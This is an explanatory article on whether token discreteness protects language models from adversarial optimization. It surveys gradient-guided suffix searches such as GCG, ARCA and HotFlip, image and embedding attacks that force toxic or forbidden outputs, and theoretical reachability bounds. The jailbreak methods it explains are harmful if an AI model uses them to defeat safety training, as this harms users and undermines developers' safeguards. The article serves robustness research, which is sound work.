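# Does the discreteness of language protect language models against adversarial optimization?

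## Tokens, gradients and the claim that discreteness protects

Adversarial optimization is the automated search for inputs that make a machine-learning model do what its developer or user did not intend. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers, where a program can change a photograph's pixel values little by little until the classifier mislabels it. Large language models work mostly on text, which is made of discrete units that cannot be changed little by little. Researchers disagree about whether this difference protects language models from the same kind of attack, and how long such protection could last.

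### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes a sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Many tokens are pieces of words, so "playing" may become "play" and "ing". If the vocabulary has $V$ entries, each token is a number from 1 to $V$. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of these numbers, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and assigns a probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ to every possible next token. To produce a reply, the model repeatedly picks a next token using these probabilities and appends it to the sequence.

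The numbers are only labels, so token 4,000 has no more in common with token 4,001 than with token 17. The model converts each token into a form it can calculate with in two steps, which Kolter (2023) explains in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk on the same work. The first step represents the token as a one-hot vector, a list of $V$ numbers with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The second multiplies this vector by the embedding matrix, a large table of learned numbers, which picks out a single row of the table. (In practice the software skips the multiplication and looks up the row.) That row is the token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers, and all later calculation in the model is smooth arithmetic on such vectors. Only the input is discrete, in that only $V$ of the points in the embedding space belong to a token.

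### How a gradient alters an image

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from some goal. Its gradient with respect to the input lists how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. Backpropagation, a standard procedure, computes the whole gradient at once, with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. An attacker who has the gradient of an image classifier's loss knows whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

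Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack. They changed every input value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss. They explain with arithmetic why so small a change matters. If a unit adds up $n$ input values with weights of average size $m$, then pushing every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the sum moves by more than 10, although no single value has changed visibly. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces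 the best-known demonstration, in which an unnoticeable change of this kind switched the model's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

Projected gradient descent repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

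where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example at most $\epsilon$ per pixel value, and $\alpha$ is the size of one step. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every value by $\alpha$, and, if the result has left the permitted region, puts it back at the nearest permitted point. That last operation is the projection $\Pi$. (Here the attacker raises the loss on the correct label. To obtain one particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss on that label instead.) Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the loss leveled off after a few steps and ended at nearly the same value each time. So an attacker on images needs neither luck nor a good starting point, and the method remains, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), the standard benchmark attack.

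Digital images are discrete too. A typical file stores each color value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. But the levels are ordered and close together, so rounding a calculated value to the nearest level changes it by at most half a level, and the attack usually still works. Text is harder to attack this way because there are no small steps between tokens and no order that determines which token comes next in a given direction.

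### The same step on text

Suppose an attacker can freely choose the tokens in a suffix, a short run at the end of a text, but cannot change the rest. The attacker can easily compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix's embeddings, but a step based on that gradient almost certainly leads to a vector that is not the embedding of any token, so no typed text can produce it. Kolter explains that the real tokens form a set of measure zero in the embedding space, so a point reached by moving freely through that space has no chance of being one of them.

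In a toy example with invented numbers, the suffix is one token long, embeddings have two coordinates, and the vocabulary has three words: *tea* at (0, 0), *rain* at (1.9, 0) and *salt* at (1, 0.8). The loss at a point $(a, b)$ is $(a-1)^2 + 4b^2$. At *tea* the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0), so descent moves to the right. A small step reaches (0.2, 0), where the loss is 0.64, but the nearest word is still *tea*, so rounding to a word undoes the step. If the attacker continues to the minimum at (1, 0), the loss falls to 0, but the nearest word is now *salt*, whose loss of 2.56 is higher than at the start. Rounding misses the best word, *rain*, which has a loss of 0.81 but is slightly farther from the minimum than *salt*.

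Removing the restriction to real tokens shows how much of the difficulty comes from it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) includes a harmless test of this, in which a 20-token suffix was meant to push two small language models into an internal state where they answer in German. When the researchers replaced the 20 tokens with 20 freely adjustable vectors and ran ordinary gradient descent, Gemma-2-2B answered in German on 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 28. (When they doubled the strength of the push, Qwen3-1.7B fell to 21, largely because it began to return empty replies.) The version restricted to real tokens did less well. This identifies the restriction as the obstacle, but the vectors can't be used to attack a deployed chatbot, since a chat window accepts only text.

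*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compares text with images more directly. The experimenters attacked MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts both, and pursued the same objective through each. They allowed the text attack 32 tokens, as many as an image takes up inside the model, and 12 times the computation. It still ended with a higher loss than the image attack, even when the image attack could change no pixel value by more than 16/255. The experimenters cautioned that better discrete methods might narrow the gap. They tested only one text optimizer from 2023, so the result could reflect either a weak optimizer or a hard problem.

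The older literature has the same ambiguity. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) noted that attackers could reduce image models to zero accuracy on almost any vision task, while attacks on text were less effective. It attributed the gap both to the discrete input and to the fact that most text attackers had queried models from outside without using gradients.

Vision research also offers a precedent for using discreteness as a deliberate defense. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that fills up as the value rises, so that small changes no longer pass smoothly into the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that a direct attack with full access to the protected model left its accuracy at 80 percent, while images built to attack a different model cut it to 67 percent. Since full access should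 never make an attacker weaker, the result showed that the gradients had become misleading while the model's weaknesses remained. The paper concluded that the encoding provided "limited value". The parallel with text is imperfect, because a thermometer code keeps the natural order of the brightness levels and a vocabulary has no natural order.

### What the attacker minimizes, and with what access

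An attack on a classifier has an obvious loss. A language model can respond in countless ways, so attackers usually choose a short output $t_1, \ldots, t_m$ and try to make it likely. Writing $x$ for the whole input, suffix included, the token-forcing loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three successive tokens of a harmless target. The probability of the whole output is then 0.004, and the loss, its negative natural logarithm, is about 5.5. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to produce the target. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.2 without changing the others lowers the loss to about 2.5.

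Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that choosing the target beforehand has a practical advantage, because one run of the model then gives every term in the formula, whereas judging a free reply requires generating it token by token. The target is usually only the opening of the reply the attacker wants, because a model that has begun a reply in a certain way tends to continue that way. The loss is therefore a proxy for the attacker's goal, and a suffix can force the opening without producing the rest.

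Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wanted. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who question in *Position* whether the field is making progress, write that the usual judge of success is another language model, and that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. This rate is also hard to interpret without the success rate for the same requests with no suffix.

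How an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of a system, and black-box attacks as those made with little or none, often with only the ability to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For the present question, access to the model's weights matters most because it lets an attacker compute gradients. An attacker who sees only outputs must search without them, a situation that Mądry and colleagues call "zero order". But Zou and colleagues built adversarial suffixes on open models and found that some also worked on closed commercial ones, so an obstacle to white-box search matters even for models whose weights are secret.

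*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) listed two problems with adapting image attacks to text: a gradient step can't be applied directly to words, and there is no clear measure of distance between two sentences. The second is mostly no longer an obstacle, which makes text easier to attack than images in one respect. An altered image of a panda must still look like a panda for the attack to prove anything, but an input to a chatbot need not resemble any original. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always leave the attacker's choice of text unbounded.

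Two kinds of attack recur in this literature, and the software developer Willison (2024) has complained that people keep confusing them. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model past its developer's restrictions, while in a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model processes for an honest user, such as an email.

### The claim in four premises

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take $32{,}000^{20}$ forms, or about $10^{90}$. A machine testing a billion suffixes per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than $10^{27}$.

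The difficulty of finding a working suffix depends on more than the $10^{90}$ possibilities. It also depends on what share of them work and how much feedback the search gets along the way. If one in a million works, random guessing will find one after about a million tries, whatever the size of the space. If the share is one in $10^{60}$, there are $10^{30}$ working suffixes, but random guessing has practically no chance of finding one. Feedback can make the search much easier. A combination lock with 20 dials of 32,000 positions each has the same $10^{90}$ settings, but if each dial clicks at its right position, a thief needs at most 640,000 trials. The token-forcing loss provides some feedback of this kind, and the dispute is largely over how much.

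The claim that discreteness protects language models therefore needs four premises:

1. Adversarial texts do not exist, or are so rare that blind guessing will not find one.
2. Gradients do not lead to them.
3. No other guidance leads to them either, whether from the model's outputs or from knowledge of how language works.
4. The search that remains costs more than real attackers can pay.

If adversarial texts do not exist, the claim doesn't need the other three premises. If some exist, it needs all three, and it fails for any attacker who finds one feasible route. The second premise has had the most explicit support. Carlini and colleagues call the discreteness of tokens a fundamental challenge for methods such as gradient descent. Zou and colleagues write that discrete inputs seem to make the search computationally difficult, and their own method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses gradients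 only to shortlist token swaps. Rando and colleagues go further and describe discrete optimization against language models as "extremely inefficient and close to random search".

None of them concluded that this makes language models safe. Rando and colleagues add that human experts write better attacks by hand than the optimizers find. This already casts doubt on the third premise, since the experts must have some source of guidance. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that improved attacks on text would eventually give attackers the control they already had through images.

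To last, the protection would have to survive better algorithms, cheaper computation and automated attackers. Any measurement of the computation an attack needs applies to a particular method, and methods differ. *TROPT* (2026) compared 14 text optimizers under the same cap on computation, and the most basic one finished far behind the rest. How long the protection survives cheaper computation depends on the size of the margin. If the price of computing halves every year, an attack that is a thousand times too expensive comes within reach in ten years, while one that is $10^{80}$ times too expensive stays out of reach for more than 250 years. Automated attackers remove the need for skilled people to design and adjust an attack, work that is left out when attacks are measured by the number of model runs.

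*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) contained both early views on whether discreteness protects language models. It called the discrete nature of text "only a temporary roadblock" for attackers, but it also described language models as "appreciably different" from the classical problems of computer vision, because searching over text took so much more computation.

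## Whether adversarial texts exist

The first premise is false in its simplest form, that no adversarial texts exist. Carlini and colleagues recall that early users of ChatGPT got around its restrictions by posing as researchers who needed samples of forbidden output. They did this without an algorithm. The premise could still be true in a narrower form, for a particular model and a particular output. That depends on whether any text of a given length produces the output and, if so, what share of texts do. In 2023 the main evidence on both points was that automated attacks kept failing, but an attack can fail either because no such text exists or because it searches badly.

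### Attacks that missed known solutions

Carlini and colleagues first ran two existing attacks against three open models. GPT-2 had no chat training, a version of LLaMA was trained to chat but not to refuse, and Vicuna was also trained to avoid toxic replies. ARCA changes tokens one position at a time, while GBDA adjusts mixtures of tokens and then turns them back into text. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens and succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could not change the marker that ends the user's message and starts the model's turn, so the chosen tokens never came directly before the reply. Earlier tests of ARCA had allowed that, which makes the task easier.

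With the free tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84 percent of cases on GPT-2, 61 percent on LLaMA and 8 percent on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded in 16, 10 and 1 percent. When the free tokens came before the question, ARCA's success rate on LLaMA fell to 2 percent. LLaMA had no safety training, and the rate fell because moving the tokens made the search harder. Vicuna's low rates therefore don't establish that its safety training made it robust.

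To learn whether attacks fail because the model is robust or because the attacks are weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They took short passages from Wikipedia, put every possible run of $N$ tokens in front of each (or a million random runs, where there were too many), and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it will probably close the bracket. They picked outputs that only about one run in a million produced, then tested whether each attack could find any run that produced them. Brute force can solve every case, because it was used to build them.

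| Free tokens allowed | Cases solved by ARCA | Cases solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The attacks failed to find these solutions most of the time, even though the solutions were not scarce. The number of free tokens ranged from 2 to 20, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. If one sequence in a million works, there are about 2,500 solutions of two tokens and about $10^{88}$ of twenty.

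A successful attack proves that an adversarial text exists, but a failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it would have succeeded on a vulnerable model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an adversarial text exists. If an attack finds such a text 11.1 percent of the time when one exists, its failure should lower that person's estimate only to 47 percent.

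Carlini and colleagues ran the test only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of compute, and only with harmless outputs. It therefore proves that the attacks were weak, but not that adversarial texts existed for Vicuna. For that, they relied on attacks on multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. When they attacked these models through the picture, they forced the chosen toxic output in 100 percent of cases. They conjectured that better text attacks would gain the same control, because the models were clearly weak to continuous inputs and the existing text attacks had missed solutions known to exist.

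Adversarial images do not by themselves show that adversarial texts exist, because almost no sequence of embeddings corresponds to a text. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), an early study of steering models with learned vectors, notes that freely adjustable embeddings can do at least as well as any discrete prompt, so their performance is an upper bound for text. An attack using such embeddings can therefore succeed even if no text would work.

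Better attacks succeeded in the same year. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gradient-guided method of Zou and colleagues had a success rate of 99 percent on Vicuna and 56 percent on Llama 2. The targets differed from those of Carlini and colleagues, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the Vicuna result shows that adversarial suffixes for that model existed and that the earlier attacks were too weak to find them.

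### Counting what a suffix can select

Existence on a few models leaves open how much control a suffix of a given length can have. Simple counting gives an upper limit. Suppose a model always picks its most probable next token. Then each suffix leads to exactly one output, and $a$ free tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ can lead to at most $V^a$ different outputs. There are $V^t$ possible outputs of length $t$, so the share within reach is at most

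$$\frac{V^a}{V^t} = V^{\,a-t}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 10-token suffixes can reach at most one in 50,000 of the possible 11-token outputs. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for models that sample their output tokens. If the prompt's length is limited to a fixed fraction of the answer's, every model has some sufficiently long answers that no prompt can reach.

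This bound does little to limit attackers, because most of the unreachable outputs are meaningless strings. An attacker can lengthen the suffix, and usually needs to force only the opening of a reply. Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt hardly changes the average loss on a much longer answer, because the prompt's influence fades as the answer grows. That would make it harder to dictate a whole document word for word, which a jailbreak does not require.

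Counting rules out some outputs but doesn't show which of the others a model can produce. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether any prompt produces a given output is NP-complete. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for finding one or proving that none exists. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a specially constructed transformer for which a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This result is about the worst case. Ordinary language models are not constructed this way, and practical software solves many large 3-SAT puzzles even though 3-SAT is hard in the worst case.

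### Fort's scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) applied the same kind of counting to embeddings. Choosing one token out of $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, which is about 15.6 for the models Fort tested. An embedding consists of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each, so an attacker who can set it freely controls $d \cdot p$ bits. The smallest Pythia model, an open model with 70 million parameters, has $d = 512$ and $p = 16$. One of its embeddings therefore has 8,192 bits, about as many as it takes to choose 520 tokens.

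Fort then supposed that an attacker must control $\chi$ bits of input to determine one bit of output. Let $\kappa$ be the number of output tokens that one free embedding can determine. Those tokens contain $\kappa \log_2 V$ bits, so

$$\chi\,\kappa \log_2 V = d\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

An attacker who controls only tokens has $\log_2 V$ bits per position instead of the $d \cdot p$ bits available through embeddings. If $\chi$ is the same for both, token attacks should be weaker than embedding attacks by a factor of $d\,p / \log_2 V$, or about 520.

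To measure $\kappa$, Fort chose a random context and a random target, added an adjustable vector to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens, and ran gradient descent until the model produced the target exactly or 300 steps had passed. He recorded the target length at which half the attempts succeeded. This length, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under attack. It shrank in proportion when the attacker could change only a fraction $f$ of each vector's coordinates, or when one perturbation had to work for $n$ different contexts and targets at once:

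$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, f\, \frac{a}{n}$$

On the 70-million-parameter model, $\kappa$ was about 24, so an attacker could force about 24 output tokens for each token embedding it controlled. On a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, $\kappa$ was about 128. On the smallest model, putting up to 100 random tokens between the attack and the target made no visible difference, and with about 2,000 tokens between them, a single embedding still determined about eight output tokens.

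The theory predicts that $\chi$ is roughly constant. Within the Pythia family it ranged from 15 to 25, although the number of parameters varied by a factor of 40. Microsoft's Phi-1 had a $\chi$ of 49, so the constant isn't universal.

Fort also attacked the 70-million-parameter model with real tokens. He needed 11.7 of them to force one output token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four, a weighted average of about eight per output token. Embeddings were therefore about 200 times as powerful as tokens, whereas the theory had predicted 520. The two attacks were much closer per bit. Forcing one bit of output took about 8 bits of token choice or 22 bits of embedding. Fort describes this as agreement within a factor of two, although his own figures give 2.6. Tokens were more efficient per bit, he suggests, because the model was trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors. He also doubts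 that trained models use all 16 bits of each number. If they don't, the difference per bit is smaller.

Fort concluded that tokenization is in some sense "a very powerful defense", because it shrinks the space an attacker controls. His measurements support a large gap between vectors and tokens, but that gap doesn't establish whether the figure of eight tokens per output token reflects what text can do.

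### Eight to one, or a weak search

Fort's token attack makes a single greedy pass through the suffix, trying every vocabulary entry in each position and keeping the best before moving to the next. Over eight positions it tests about 400,000 of some $10^{37}$ possible suffixes. It cannot find pairs of tokens that work only together, unless the first happens to score best by itself. This search needed eight tokens, but the true requirement may be much lower. A counting argument shows only that reliably forcing arbitrary targets takes about one adversarial token per output token.

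Later results are much closer to that limit. In *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write attack algorithms, the best algorithm used a 15-token suffix to lower the loss on ten random target tokens to 0.12. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 89 percent for each target token if the loss is averaged over the target, and higher if it is summed. The study also mentions that such suffixes should exist whenever they are longer than the target, because a suffix can contain the target and an instruction to repeat it, which takes a few extra tokens.

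These experiments used models with billions of parameters and no surrounding text, while Fort used a model with 70 million parameters and a 40-token context. A model that small may be poor at repeating text when instructed to, so its real capacity could be lower. The greedy search probably accounts for much of the eight-to-one ratio, but measuring how much would require running a stronger optimizer on the same small model.

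Even taken at face value, the eight-to-one ratio would not stop an attacker. Forcing a ten-token opening would take about 80 tokens, and chatbots routinely accept much longer messages. However, a model with safety training can refuse to repeat a harmful sentence, so the repetition trick may fail on forbidden tokens even if it works on random ones.

### Which outputs prompts can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied the question with control theory, the study of which states a system can be steered into. They call an output reachable from a given text if some added prompt makes the model produce it. They took Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction.

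When the target was the token that came next in a Wikipedia text, they found a prompt at least 97 percent of the time on all three models they tested. These targets were often easy, since a good language model often ranks the true next token highly anyway. For the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, they found prompts for only 46 percent of them on Falcon-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet four prompt tokens or fewer were enough for some of the least likely targets, and among the targets they reached, those with a low initial rank did not need longer prompts.

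Limited prompt capacity cannot easily explain the other 54 percent. Falcon-7b has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so ten free tokens can carry 160 bits, and specifying a single target token takes only 16. Either the fixed passage constrains the model in ways this count ignores, or the search missed prompts that would have worked. Bhargava and colleagues note that their method gives only a lower bound on what is reachable. They used the gradient-guided search of Zou and colleagues for prompts of four or more tokens, and later optimizers are stronger.

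They also proved a bound from the other side, for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer where information passes between positions. The layer's output at each position mixes a contribution from the fixed text with one from the free tokens. A desired output is unreachable with $k$ free tokens if, at any position $i$,

$$\big\lVert Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp} \big\rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

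The left-hand side is the size of the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the desired output. The factor $\gamma_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest size an embedding can have. If the left-hand side is too large, $k$ tokens cannot cancel that part of the contribution. But the right-hand side grows with $k$, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. The theorem covers one layer, and nobody has turned it into a guarantee that a complete chatbot cannot produce some harmful reply.

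More recent work has found models hard to steer. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) call a model controllable if a user can get every desired value of some property, such as the formality of a text, from every starting prompt. The models they tested rarely met this standard, even on simple tasks. At first sight, this supports the premise that adversarial texts are rare.

But their method estimates reach by sampling prompts, and it deliberately ignores outcomes that are rare among the samples. Their formula requires 528 samples to be 95 percent sure of seeing every one of ten possible outcomes that occurs at least 1 percent of the time. For outcomes as rare as one in a million, it requires about 5.3 million. An adversarial suffix may be rarer than that by dozens of orders of magnitude, and this sampling would never reveal it. Their results describe what users can expect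 from ordinary prompts, but they don't rule out the single exception an attacker would need.

### What free embeddings add

The limits on tokens don't apply to an attacker who can set embeddings directly. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi constructed a small transformer in which one free vector can select any of the $V^N$ possible outputs of length $N$, while one real token can select only $V$ of them. The vector's first coordinate encodes the first output token, its second coordinate encodes the second, and so on, and the model reads them in order.

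Ordinary models contain no such machinery, but they show the effect in a weaker form. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. When they instead adjusted a single free vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences. That is more than 32,000 single-token prompts could ever select, and they did not search exhaustively.

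They also found a limit on what free vectors can do. Attention gives each position $i$ a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that determine how much it draws on every other position $j$. An added vector at position 0 takes a share $A'_{i0}$ of that attention and scales the rest down evenly:

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0})$$

The vector can therefore push the layer's output in a fixed direction, but it cannot make the layer attend to different parts of the text. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. They could then teach it to sort in descending order by changing its weights, but not by prefix-tuning, which inserts free vectors at every layer. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues from probability theory that a prompt conditions a predictor the model learned in training,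 and that for some tasks no prompt is enough unless the weights also change.

Researchers dispute how much the attention limit matters in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that longer prefixes shift the overall attention pattern further from the original, and attributes the poor results of prefix-tuning to other causes. Either way, the limit gives little protection against jailbreaks. Petrov and colleagues agree that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, and a jailbreak typically asks for something the model could do before its safety training.

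Experiments on open models support this. Schwinn and colleagues applied the sign-of-gradient step used in image attacks to the embeddings of several open models with safety training. When they optimized the vectors separately for each harmful request, they got at least one harmful reply to practically every request on every model, with orders of magnitude less computation than token attacks. The result depends partly on allowing several tries. On Llama 2, the success rate was as low as 68.5 percent when they counted only the reply at the moment the model first produced the target opening, and 100 percent when they counted every reply during the optimization. The method also recovered knowledge that developers had tried to remove. It extracted more information than direct questions did from a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

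To attack the embeddings directly, an attacker needs the model's weights and has to run the model on their own machine, where the input doesn't have to be text. Discreteness therefore doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. Such an attacker could also retrain the model to stop refusing, but Schwinn and colleagues found that attacking the embeddings took less computation and worked at least as well.

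### Inputs that never become tokens

Some deployed systems accept continuous inputs, such as images, from people who have no access to the weights. In a typical multimodal model, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and a further layer maps these into the token embedding space. The language model processes them alongside the embeddings of the user's words. An attacker can move these vectors in small steps by altering the image, but only within the range that the encoder can produce.

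Carlini and colleagues reached 100 percent this way. They ran up to 500 steps of projected gradient descent from a random image against four versions of three open systems, with no effective limit on how far the pixels could move. Small changes were enough, but their average size differed by a factor of more than four between systems, so design details affect how easy the attack is. The attack needed gradients from the target model. Whether such images also work on closed systems depends on transfer, which affects how difficult real attacks are. Carlini and colleagues expected audio and other new types of input to allow similar attacks.

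The weakness has persisted beyond the systems of 2023. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes a method by Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia of Florida International University that computes tiny pixel changes for the same purpose. In tests on BLIP-2, an open multimodal model, the altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. This effect is much weaker than forcing a chosen phrase every time, but the number of harmful responses is a closer measure of actual harm.

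Besides pictures, such inputs include documents that some systems look up and pass to the language model as vectors instead of text, as Fort points out. Whoever controls the document store controls those embeddings directly. In Fort's experiments, one embedding was enough to determine dozens of output tokens, and more than a hundred on the larger models.

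## Choosing token swaps with gradients

An attacker who can submit only text has to end up with actual tokens, and can use gradients to search for them. In gradient-guided swap search, the attacker uses the gradient to estimate which replacement of one token by another would lower the loss, then runs the model to check. The toy example with *tea*, *rain* and *salt* supports the second premise, that gradients don't help find such tokens, only for an attacker who follows the gradient in small steps.

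### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose one token of the suffix has the embedding $e_{\text{old}}$, and the attacker considers replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e_{\text{new}}$. Over a short distance a smooth function is almost a straight line, so

$$L(e_{\text{new}}) \approx L(e_{\text{old}}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient at the old token. The dot product multiplies the change in each coordinate by the rate at which the loss changes with that coordinate, and adds up the results. The gradient is the same whichever replacement the attacker considers. After one run of the model and one backpropagation, a single multiplication by the embedding matrix therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. Without the estimate, each token would need its own run.

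Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, applied this to a classifier that sorts news stories by topic and reads them character by character. They wrote the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. Changing character $a$ to character $b$ takes 1 away from entry $a$ and adds 1 to entry $b$, so the estimated change in loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

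This is the same quantity as before, because an embedding is a one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding matrix. Altering at most 10 percent of the characters made the classifier mislabel more than 90 percent of the stories with a confidence of at least 0.9. Swapping whole words in film reviews worked for only 2 percent of the reviews, but that test allowed only one or two swaps, and only between words of similar meaning, restrictions that an attacker on a chatbot doesn't face.

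Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, averaged the gradient over many inputs to find short sequences that cause the same error whatever text they are added to. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90 percent to below 1 percent on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. They also tried projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, and found that choosing swaps with the gradient estimate converged faster.

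*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search for a harmless purpose, to find prompts that bring out what a model already knows. The method takes one position in the prompt, lists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each and keeps the best. With the prompts it found, the language model RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91 percent accuracy, against 85 percent with a human-written prompt. On a test of factual knowledge, the prompts raised the share of correct answers from 34.1 to 43.3 percent. So by 2020, searches guided by gradients could already find prompts that worked better than human-written ones, at least on small models and easy goals.

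### Why the estimate needs checking

The estimate assumes a short step, but swapping tokens often moves the embedding a long way. In a toy example, embeddings have a single coordinate $e$ and the loss is $(e-1)^2$. The current token is at $e = 0$, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is $-2$. The two alternative tokens are at $e = 1$ and $e = 3$.

| Token at | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
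| 1 | $1 + 1 \times (-2) = -1$ | 0 |
| 3 | $1 + 3 \times (-2) = -5$ | 4 |

The estimate ranks the token at 3 first, although it has the highest loss of the three. It also predicts negative losses, which are impossible because the loss is a square. Both errors arise because the estimate extends the slope at 0 in a straight line, while the true curve turns upward at 1. An attacker who runs the model on both alternatives gets their true losses and picks the one with the lower loss.

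*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the general fault. The dot product combines the direction of a swap with its length, so a distant token can score well just because it is distant. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, had tried to correct for distance in ARCA, the method that later missed most of the known solutions in the tests by Carlini and colleagues. ARCA computes the gradient at several randomly chosen tokens instead of only at the current one, and averages the results. In the toy example, the gradients at 0, 1 and 3 are $-2$, 0 and 4, with an average of about 0.67. A positive slope favors smaller values of $e$, so the averaged estimate correctly prefers the token at 1 to the token at 3. (It also wrongly prefers the current token to both.)

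ARCA searches for a prompt and an output together. When it changes an output token, a single run of the model gives the exact probability of every possible token at that position, given the tokens before it, so ARCA needs the gradient only to estimate the effect on later tokens. Like AutoPrompt, it then tests the best $k$ candidates exactly.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, repeats five steps:

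1. Run the model once forward and once backward to get the gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. For each position, list the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from these lists, each of which changes one token.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 new suffixes to get its true loss.
5. Continue with the suffix that has the lowest loss.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120 candidates and tests 512 of them. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so one attack took 256,000 evaluations. Testing all 640,000 swaps at every step would have taken 320 million.

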